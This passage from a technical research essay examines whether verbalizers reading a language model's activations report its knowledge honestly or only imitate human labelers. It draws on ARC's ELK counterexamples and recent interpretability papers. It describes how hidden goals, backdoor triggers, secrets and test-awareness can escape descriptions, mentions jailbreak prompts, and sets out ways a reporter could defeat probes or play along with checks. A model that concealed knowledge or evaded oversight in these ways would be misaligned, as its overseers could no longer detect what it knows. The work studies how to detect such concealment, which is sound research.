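The verbalizer might keep some of the target's tendency to conceal, since it starts from the same weights. The warm start teaches it a new task, but mostly on ordinary text that gives it no practice in disclosing secrets. If the reconstructor can infer the secret from the rest of the description, reconstruction training will do little to remove that tendency. A developer could check whether descriptions omit the secret by scoring them with a second reconstructor, built from the model before it acquired the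 secret. That reconstructor couldn't supply the missing belief, so its error should fall noticeably when the developer adds the secret to the description.

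## Knowledge that does not fit human concepts

A target model may know things in a form with no ready human counterpart. A verbalizer would have difficulty putting them into words even if nothing in its training favored human simulation. When a verbalizer leaves out a forged painting, a secret password or a safety test, the cause may be its training or its access to activations, but not a lack of words, since people have words for all three.

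### Ontology mismatch

An *ontology* here is the set of things and properties that someone uses to model the world. In ARC's test case, it is the set of nodes in a Bayes net. The human's and the predictor's ontologies match if each human node is also a node of the predictor under another name. T, the translation from the predictor's nodes to human ones, then only has to relabel them. In an *ontology mismatch*, the value of a human node depends on many of the predictor's nodes in a complicated way, so T requires substantial computation. Both nets may still predict the same footage well.

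An AI can know the answer to a question without having the concepts the question uses. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, it ought to say yes, because its knowledge of the fields is enough to answer the question even if it has no variable for chairs.

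*ARC's first technical report* calls learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. ARC reached this view by improving the labelers until only the mapping problem remained. The last strategy of this kind, *imitative generalization*, uses a machine to search for the change to people's own Bayes net that would let them best predict the footage. Ideally, the search would add something like an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the net that predicts best may have no node for diamonds, or it may keep the node but change what it stands for, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have an excellent model of the vault but be unable to use it to tell where the diamond is.

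Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. We might find ourselves in it within a few years, even if discovering its rules unaided would have taken tens of thousands. The right correspondence between the code and the world we know might be obvious once someone found it. They want a procedure for recognizing such a correspondence in any model, but they don't have one. They couldn't say whether this problem made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. The other main difficulty they name is a predictor that runs its own learning or planning process internally.

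### Cells and gliders

ARC's most precise example uses the Game of Life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In ARC's version, people see only sensor readings of the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

The predictor has learned the rules and represents individual cells. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that contradict the sensor readings, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. People instead explain the readings with objects. Objects of kind D have size 5, move diagonally, and come out of "active" regions on 2 percent of steps. D is a glider, but people in this world don't know that it is made of cells.

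Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. Let p(s) be the predictor's probability for a history s, and c(s) the readings that s would produce. The two reporters answer:

- direct translator: Σ p(s) · G(s)
- human simulator: Σ p(s) · P(D | c(s))

The sums run over all histories to which the predictor still assigns nonzero probability. G(s) is 1 if the glider's pattern of cells is at that place and time in s, and 0 otherwise. P(D | c(s)) is the probability a person would assign to D after seeing the readings.

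Suppose the count in one block falls by five as the count in the adjacent block rises by five. A person is 95 percent sure that a D has crossed the boundary. The predictor assigns only 0.1 probability to histories with a glider there, and 0.9 to histories in which five cells died on one side and five unrelated cells came alive on the other. All these histories produce the same readings, so the simulator outputs 0.95 and the translator outputs 0.1.

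To compute G, the translator must store the arrangements of cells that people mean by "D". A glider fits in a square of three by three cells, so nine yes-or-no values can record one of its shapes. An object filling a square of 1,000 by 1,000 could require a million. The simulator instead needs the human rules for objects, and the rule for the huge object may be as short as the rule for D, which gives a size, a direction, a speed and a rate of appearance. ARC assumes that these rules grow more slowly than the number of cells, while the stored patterns grow in proportion to it. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore more complex than the simulator, so a complexity penalty would favor the simulator.

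This depends on the translator having to store each pattern cell by cell. A regular pattern would have a shorter description, and a translator might find objects by what they do. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) explores the second idea by searching a model for the "reason" behind correlations in its output. For instance, a glider that travels from one block to the next makes the two blocks' counts correlate. ARC says the same approach would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory, but chose the Game of Life because it is much simpler.

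### Models that learn from human text

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a mismatch as deep as the one between objects and atoms, and think that if one did occur, translation might be relatively easy to pick out. They also consider an AI that predicts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messier case, in which a model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people might not even recognize them as concepts. They give large language models as an example of systems that could turn out this way.

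There is a good case for optimism about language models, because a model that predicts human writing has to represent what people write about, in roughly the terms they use. If the inhabitants of the Game of Life wrote about D, a model trained on their writing would probably acquire a representation of D that is linked to the word for it. Much of the translation would then exist before anyone trained a verbalizer.

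Familiarity with human language also helps a human simulator, so ARC doubted that a predictor's existing model of people would make ELK easier. Human concepts make an honest answer easier to express, but they don't necessarily make a verbalizer more likely to give it.

The pessimistic argument is that a model benefits from any pattern that improves its predictions or raises its score in training, whether or not anyone has named that pattern. Reinforcement learning might, for example, produce a representation of passages that a grader is likely to skim. Christiano and colleagues warn that as models surpass people, it may become less clear whether a model is explaining its own beliefs or only predicting what a human would say. They also find the optimistic story plausible, but in 2021 they thought nobody knew enough to be confident in it.

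### What models are ready to say

Newer research gives some idea of how much of a model's processing is connected to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the Jacobian lens to identify what a model is poised to say. The lens estimates how a small change to an activation would, on average, affect the model's final layer at the same and later tokens:

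J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying an activation h by J and applying the model's usual output step ranks the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that the lens picks out the *J-space*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as a reportable part of the activations within a band of middle layers. A verbalizer that reads a layer outside this band may therefore find less reportable content.

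According to Anthropic, the J-space supports flexible reasoning. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space.

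These results support part of the optimistic case. A model that plans several steps ahead to mislead a grader would presumably need flexible reasoning, and therefore representations linked to words. However, the lens defines each direction by a token in the vocabulary, so it can't find a concept that no token expresses. Blocking the J-space shows that reasoning depends on it, but the same reasoning may also depend on things the lens misses. A model can also express some of what lies outside the J-space, such as a simple fact that someone asks for.

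#### Concepts that need a phrase

Many familiar concepts don't fit in one token. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give a model a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", the model should first infer "black hole". The Jacobian lens returns only "black", which could just as well be the start of "black coffee".

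Concept Lens has the model expand such clues into candidate phrases, using the original prompt as context. It then runs the model on a fixed text containing each candidate, derives a vector for the phrase, and scores how closely that vector matches the original activation. On 2,400 prompts for each of five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten in 36.6 percent of cases with clues from the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with clues from another lens. The figure for an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts was 21.7 percent.

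When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the lens. So the activation usually matched the phrase, but the search had missed it. A concept missing from a readout may well be present in the activation.

The prompt could have suggested some of the candidate phrases, as in text inversion. But the score depends on the activation, not on how likely the model was to propose a phrase. Replacing one concept's vector with another's also shifted the model's answers toward the replacement, which is evidence that the model uses these representations.

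The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both puzzles in one pair, although one of them contradicted itself. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. The model had apparently represented a problem that its answer left out, and an ordinary phrase was enough to describe it. A verbalizer that writes whole sentences should in principle express far more than a list of tokens can. But all the target concepts in the main test were phrases people already use, so the results provide little evidence about concepts for which no phrase exists.

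#### Information a model cannot put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more speculative concern that activations may contain "unverbalizable" information. Their example is a *backdoor*, a behavior a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though researchers can detect it by examining the model's internals.

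This needn't involve an ontology mismatch, because the trigger could be an ordinary word. The information may affect the model's behavior without being connected to the parts of the network that produce descriptions. A verbalizer inherits those parts from the target, so it could also be unable to describe the information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this doesn't seem to have limited their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, since an auditor can't easily notice what NLA descriptions leave out. They also compared NLA descriptions with the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into learned features, and found strong agreement. But the comparison measured whether features support the claims in a description, so a feature missing from every description would not have lowered the score.

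### What unexplained variance can hide

The NLAs in Anthropic's paper reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures squared distance between vectors, and a concept's share of that distance can be very different from its importance to the model, so these scores do not show that the NLAs express 60 to 80 percent of what the target knows. According to Anthropic, for example, J-space patterns affect reasoning despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for the two Haiku models throughout training, yet did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions revealed. Differences between the target models make that comparison hard to interpret, but it does not support using FVE to measure knowledge across models.

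The unexplained 20 to 40 percent of the variance could include grammatical detail, noise, or facts that didn't fit in the description, so it isn't necessarily knowledge that language can't express. Some of it may only reflect limited training, since FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Descriptions could omit something important even when FVE is very high. FVE measures variation around the mean activation, so anything that contributes the same amount to every activation adds nothing to the variance. If a model represented a hidden goal equally strongly at every token, the reconstructor could include it as a constant, and no description would have to mention it. Rare information also has little effect on FVE. If a backdoor trigger appears in one activation in 10,000 and accounts for 20 percent of the variance there, it accounts for 0.002 percent of the total,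 assuming all activations vary about equally.

A better test of importance is to put a reconstruction back into the target model and see how its output changes. In the rabbit couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the end of the first line with one rebuilt from the description about a mouse. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because its plan was spread over several tokens or mattered more at another layer. Unlike FVE, this test can show whether a reconstruction contains what the model uses for a particular task.

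### Absent, unspoken or misnamed

When a verbalizer fails to report a concept, that concept may be absent from the activation, present but unreported, or reported as the nearest familiar idea. Narrow ELK treats these cases differently. Suppose the target represents how closely a grader will read each passage, and predicts that the grader will skip a certain claim. An auditor asks, "Will the grader check this claim?"

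If the model makes this prediction at a different layer or token, the concept is absent from the activation the verbalizer receives. An answer of "yes" is still a failure under narrow ELK, because the model as a whole knows that answer is wrong. The remedy is to read activations from more layers and tokens. If the model never makes the prediction, a wrong answer may be confabulation, but there is no knowledge to elicit.

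If the activation contains the prediction and an oracle still answers "yes", the failure is clear, because the question is concrete and has an ordinary answer. An NLA receives no question, so omitting the prediction is not strictly a wrong answer, though it will mislead an auditor who takes the omission to mean "no". Omitting knowledge is acceptable when it has no bearing on anything people can ask.

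The verbalizer might also call the passage "an informal aside", because graders often skim informal passages. This description is harder to catch because it sounds sensible and may be true. It becomes a failure under narrow ELK if the verbalizer relies on it to answer the question about the grader and gets the answer wrong. Simplifying is not a failure in itself. The translator in the Game of Life correctly reports a D even though it discards almost everything about the cells.

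A probe can show that a concept is present, but a linear probe may miss one stored in a more complicated form. Training a probe also requires labeled examples, so someone must think of the concept first.

The same requirement limits the existing evidence. The clearest documented omissions involve digits, secret words and the suspicion of being tested. These are all easy to put into words, so ontology mismatch doesn't explain why verbalizers omit them. Existing tests can't show how often a model knows something that nobody has named.

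## Limits on the verbalizer that might favor honest translation

Neither labelled answers nor reconstruction reliably favors an honest verbalizer, so a developer may want to restrict what the verbalizer can read or constrain its answers, in the hope that this will hinder a human simulator more than a direct translator. Entrants to the ELK contest proposed many such restrictions, and the Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each. Most counterexamples assume that simulating the labeler is much simpler and faster than translating. That assumption may be false for a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target, but several of the counterexamples could arise in ordinary training.

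### Reading fewer activations

In the SmartVault example, the human simulator needs the predicted camera footage, while the direct translator needs the intermediate results used to predict it. Limiting how much of the predictor the reporter may read could therefore rule out the simulator. Some contest entrants suggested penalizing the reporter for each variable it uses, or showing it a random part of the predictor's state. Others suggested giving a second model whatever the reporter reads, and penalizing the reporter if that model could reconstruct the footage.

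An example shows how such a penalty can backfire. Suppose the predictor has no single variable for whether the diamond is on its pedestal, so a reporter has to work this out from n variables, such as the positions of the doors, the thief and the thief's bag. Another variable records whether the camera will play a recording of the undisturbed room. The developer penalizes the reporter for every variable it reads, but lets it choose what to read next based on what it has already read.

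The direct translator reads n variables for every plan. The human simulator starts with the recording variable. If the recording will play, people will believe the diamond is safe, so the simulator answers "yes" and stops. Otherwise people will see what really happens, and the simulator has to read the other n variables too. If a fraction p of the plans use the recording, the average number of variables read is:

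- direct translator: n
- human simulator: p · 1 + (1 − p)(n + 1) = n + 1 − pn

The simulator reads fewer variables on average than the translator whenever p, the share of plans that use the recording, is greater than 1/n. If n is 50 and a tenth of the plans use the recording, the simulator reads 46 variables on average and the translator reads 50. Penalizing each variable read then favors the simulator, which misses every theft that the recording hides.

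The developer could apply the penalty only to plans simple enough to rule out a recording. The translator would then read 50 variables and the simulator 51. But if the predictor also has a variable for whether a diamond will be visible on screen, the simulator can answer from that variable alone, whatever the plan. More generally, the Alignment Research Center points out that determining what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

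This could happen with an ordinary language model. Its activations probably make it easy to tell that a prompt is a multiple-choice question. That may be enough to predict that a labeler will call the prompt a test, but whether the model believes it is being tested could depend on much more.

Most verbalizers don't select what they read, because the developer fixes the layer and often the token. ARC objects to a fixed selection because a predictor may not keep a given kind of fact in a predictable place. If the predictor maintains a list of claims in an internal language, a claim's position might depend on the order in which the predictor detected things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when NLAs for a later layer missed the hidden motive that descriptions from an earlier layer mentioned. The problem is fairly common, but it deprives a verbalizer of information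 rather than making its reports dishonest.

Randomly hiding activations fails to favor honest translation when the simulator needs much less information than the translator. Suppose each activation has a 50% chance of staying visible. A translator that needs three particular activations can answer one time in eight. If any one of 20 activations reveals the topic of the text, a simulator that needs only the topic fails about one time in a million. Almost every selection that permits translation therefore also permits simulation. Many activations tend to carry information about the text, so this could easily happen in practice.

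The position of the activations a verbalizer reads also matters. ARC considered penalizing a reporter for using downstream parts of the predictor, close to the predicted footage. A language model partly reverses this order, because the visible prompt is its input. The earliest layers contain the words in their most direct form, and the model's conclusions appear later. Restricting a verbalizer to early layers would therefore favor text inversion over translation. Restricting it to tokens before the reply makes more sense, because their activations can't reflect the finished reply, although they may contain the target's plan for it.

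### Answering through a small set of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit how much information reaches the verbalizer. Their encoder scores each activation a of the target model against 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the result back into a vector:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and TopK keeps the 16 highest scores. The decoder, a copy of the target with a low-rank adapter, receives a′ and a question and writes an answer. Since the encoder never receives the question, it has to find concepts that are useful for many questions. An automated procedure has described each concept from the texts that activate it most, so an auditor can look up the active ones.

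The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads 32 tokens of web text. The encoder compresses the activations of the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues train both parts on this task, then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as the user's job. They use only dialogues in which the target's answers to several questions are consistent with the assumption, so the labels depend partly on the target's behavior.

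A similar proposal in the ELK contest was to compress the predictor's state so that it could still answer many questions but no longer revealed the observations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the counterexample of a compressor that works out what a person would conclude from the footage and encodes only that. This encoding is more compact than one that supports translation because it drops everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, but it also reproduces their mistakes. ARC wasn't sure that any compressor could do this efficiently, since the most naive version has to enumerate every possible world. It expected the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

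Huang and colleagues' encoder is a single linear layer, so it can't compute a person's conclusions and can only select from what the target has already computed. The counterexample needs a more powerful compressor, such as the encoder they suggest as an extension, which reads across several tokens. Their decoder, however, is a full language model and can simulate a labeler from whatever text reaches it.

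The concept lists could carry a good deal of text. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the list for each token can carry up to 196 bits, even without the scores. Identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17 bits. A linear encoder can't pack information that tightly, but some of its concepts stand for particular words, such as "handbag" or "denim".

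#### What the bottleneck changed

The bottleneck did little harm on questions about users. With enough pretraining, the decoder did about as well on gender and age, two attributes left out of its training, as a LatentQA decoder that received whole activations.

Results were more mixed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. Huang and colleagues gave the decoder activations from the prompt and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When a prompt disguised the harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the request 50 percent of the time, and every other method scored below 30 percent. Another prompt split the request into three words in a storytelling game, and the decoder did more than three times as well on it when the researchers removed the bottleneck at test time. Both prompts contained the request, so text inversion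 could have produced the right answers. The storytelling result may only mean that the bottleneck lost some of the words.

A test with secret hints has the same weakness. The target received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. The decoders revealed the shortcut much more often than the target did when asked, but they read activations from the message that contained it.

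Another experiment rules out text inversion. Huang and colleagues took the activations of a message that said only "Hi." and added a vector for a concept, such as oceans. Their decoder named the concept much more often than the LatentQA decoder or the target model itself did. But the decoder only had to notice an artificially strong concept, not report a belief, as was also true of the oracle that detected the pirate vector.

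The bottleneck also influenced which solution training found, as a regularizer should. Once it is removed, the decoder has the same architecture as the LatentQA decoder, and both had the same training data, but the decoder trained with the bottleneck did substantially better on jailbreaks. This doesn't show that the bottleneck favored translation, though, because text inversion can solve the jailbreak task.

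#### Checking answers against concepts

An auditor can compare the decoder's answer with the list of active concepts. When the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. But when the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of a highly active concept mentioned legal or formal contexts.

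Huang and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the target represents legal concerns. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the decoder's answer came from the same concepts and the question invited an answer about self-interest. The concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in much unrelated text. Running the same check on harmless requests would help show whether it is.

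The other example is more convincing. When the target wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, the decoder's output included times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing date-related neurons, which shows that the association with dates influenced the answer.

Even an accurate concept list can be hard to interpret. In one dialogue, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the encoder received only the activations from the user's question about hormones. The relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which nobody had mentioned. The decoder can learn that these names indicate a man, but a person reading the list might think the conversation was about someone called Luis.

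### Training on the effects of interventions

A developer can also change something in the target's computation, measure the effect and train a verbalizer to predict it. The training answers come from the target itself, so training never penalizes a verbalizer for correctly describing how the target behaves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train "explainers" this way in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

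In one task, the target completes "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a list of countries. The researchers replace its activations at one token, in one block of layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what. The explainer receives the text, the inserted vector and its location, and predicts the result. In the other task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

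| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations: fully correct | Removed hint: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These scores are weak evidence of how well the explainers read activations. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained the Qwen explainer without the inserted vector, its score on the first task fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent. It could get most answers right from the text and the location of the change. When Llama was the target, for instance, replacing the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 training examples. In the hint task, the explainer receives no activations. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict how Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, which would also explain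 its large lead over Llama.

In a related experiment, explainers learned to describe individual features of the target from automatically written labels. Another model then used each description to predict where the feature would be active. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, an explainer built from the same model scored 45.1 out of 100 on this measure, slightly above the 43.3 for the labels it had learned from. An explainer built from Qwen3-8B scored only 40.6. Explainers were sometimes right where their labels were wrong. It is encouraging that a verbalizer doesn't always copy the errors in its labels. But these errors probably varied from feature to feature, and a labeler who always answers from the text makes errors that are much easier to learn.

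#### A reporter that plays along

One proposal in ARC's contest used the reporter itself to define interventions. For example, to find out what would follow if the diamond were in the thief's bag, the developer finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that it is there, reruns the later computation, and asks the reporter more questions. People then judge whether the answers are consistent with each other.

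In the counterexample, the reporter monitors one part of the computation, which ARC calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has tampered with the signal, the reporter treats the tampering as a code for the hypothetical and answers as a person imagining it would. Changing the signal takes a smaller edit than changing everything that would be different if the diamond had moved, so the developer's search picks that edit. The reporter's answers are then all consistent.

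This reporter is contrived, since it needs a special signal and a code for hypotheticals. It also relies on people checking only the reporter's own answers. Li, Guo and colleagues check predictions against the target's actual output, which the explainer can't fake. NLA steering has the same advantage when researchers edit a description and see whether the target's behavior changes to match.

A simpler form of playing along could arise in ordinary training. Suppose a developer takes the museum model that secretly believes the Vermeer is a forgery and replaces its activations with those of the ordinary model. The developer measures how this changes the insurance value the model recommends for the painting, and trains a verbalizer to predict the change. The verbalizer might learn to do this and still answer "yes" when an auditor asks whether the model believes the painting is genuine. The training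 doesn't connect the two questions, and their wording makes them easy to tell apart. Li, Guo and colleagues, for example, explicitly ask in their prompts what would happen if someone added a feature.

The developer could make this harder by asking the ordinary question about altered activations without mentioning the alteration, and taking the label from the measured behavior. The verbalizer might still detect that the activations are unnatural, so the developer would need to test it on unaltered beliefs.

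### Similar answers for similar activations

As another restriction, a developer could penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only a little. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera and shows a film of the diamond on it. On successive attempts the screen goes up in 1 second, half a second, a quarter of a second and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it move. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth, because that is what a labeler would believe.

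Let R(h) be the probability that a verbalizer answers "yes" given the activation h. For two nearby activations h₁ and h₂, the penalty could be

|R(h₁) − R(h₂)| / ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter has to change its answer abruptly. Physical quantities can cause the same problem, since a small change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it ends up.

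This counterexample is plausible for language models. The ordinary and retrained museum models read the same sentence, so their activations might be only 0.1 apart. If an honest verbalizer's probability of "yes" drops from 0.99 to 0.01 over that distance, its penalty is 9.8. A verbalizer that answers "yes" for both models has a penalty of zero. Denamganaï's tests of an NLA suggest the same problem, because altering a claim in a description worsened the reconstruction much less than a harmless paraphrase did. Distance between activations may therefore reflect wording more than meaning.

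Gradual change is a more useful test when a developer knows which direction in activation space matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it at increasing strengths. On the three evaluations where the unaltered model showed appreciable awareness, NLA descriptions mentioned it steadily less often as the strength increased. A verbalizer that ignored the vector and relied only on the unchanged prompt would not have shown this trend.

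### Agreement among verbalizers

A developer could train several verbalizers with different data or random starting points and keep those that agree with the rest. ARC objects that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If training could produce even one direct translator, most of the problem would be solved.

Human simulators can also agree with one another more than translators do, because a translator may occasionally misread an activation, whereas a simulator only needs to recover the gist of the sentence. Suppose seven of ten verbalizers simulate the same labeler and three translate. On the retrained museum model, the simulators all report that the painting is genuine and outvote the translators. This counterexample is realistic, since developers who train several verbalizers on similar labels should expect them to share mistakes.

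Checking for agreement among samples removes errors that vary at random, which is why Bauer and colleagues' oracle was much more reliable when most of its samples gave the same secret word. To remove shared errors, a developer would need verbalizers that err for different reasons. One could start as a copy of the target made before it learned a secret, and another could come from a different model family. But both could still simulate a labeler who read the same text, so an auditor can learn more from their disagreements than from their agreement.

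### Updating the verbalizer as the target changes

Many machine learning researchers hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because keeping it honest takes only small updates. A developer could try this with a verbalizer by training it for an early version of the target and adjusting it for each later version. As with ARC's series of reporters, this may fail once the target learns a second way of representing the world, because imitating the labeler may then be simpler than adding a translation for the new one.

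A predictor might itself learn to convert between its old and new representations, and the verbalizer could build on that conversion. But the Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor may improve its predictions more by putting the same resources into the new method until it replaces the old one.

It seems plausible that ordinary training could give a model a new way of representing something. The assumption that translating this representation would be harder than imitating the labeler is more pessimistic, and may often be false for concepts close to human language.

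Moderate changes to the target model seem to cause few problems for the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. They usually train NLAs for Claude models on versions from early in post-training, and the NLAs also appear to work on the pretrained model and on other versions derived from it.

Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers on features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored how well they described its activations. An explainer built from Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 49.7 out of 100, one built from the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, and one built from Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The two Llama models have very similar activations, and explainers generally did better the more their own activations resembled the target's. This suggests that the ability to read activations carries over between related versions,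 but it doesn't test whether a verbalizer can report information found only in the newer version.

Updating a verbalizer can even make it worse. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were less able to name a secret word after training on activations from the model that hid it, because the labels never mentioned the word. A developer who updates a verbalizer should therefore keep the earlier version and compare the two versions' answers. If only the earlier version reports something about the new target, the update may have taught the verbalizer to leave it out.

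### Penalizing knowledge of the labeler

A human simulator has to contain a model of the labeler, so a developer could look for that model inside the verbalizer. Contest entrants suggested training a second model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's internal activations, and penalizing the reporter if the second model predicted well. They also suggested measuring how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well. Both methods need a task on which predicting people differs from answering correctly, such as predicting what people say when they are unsure.

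The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator whose inner workings are disguised. Its extreme form uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic idea that could make a program so hard to analyze that others can only use it by running it. A second model could then get nothing useful from the simulator's inner workings. If simulation is much simpler than translation, the simulator may still be simpler than the translator even with the obfuscation added.

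Training is very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation by accident, but much weaker obfuscation would defeat these proposals, and the penalty encourages it. If a developer penalizes a verbalizer whenever a particular probe finds a model of the labeler, training can lower the penalty by changing how the verbalizer stores that model so that the probe misses it.

Verbalizers start as language models that already predict human writing well, so even an honest one would probably contain an excellent model of the labeler that it didn't use to answer. The penalty would lower its score for having that model, or training would damage abilities it needs for writing clear answers. To avoid this, the developer would have to detect whether the verbalizer uses its model of the labeler, which is much harder than detecting whether it has one.

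A related proposal, which doesn't require looking for a model of the labeler, penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator would tend to do so because it needs only the observations and can ignore how a particular predictor represents the world. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that first checks whether it is connected to the expected predictor and gives inconsistent answers if it isn't. Training would be unlikely to produce this check unless the developer penalized simulators that lacked it. Comparing a reporter's answers across predictors is therefore safer as a test after training than as a penalty during it. For example, a developer could give a verbalizer activations from both museum models and see whether its answers differ.
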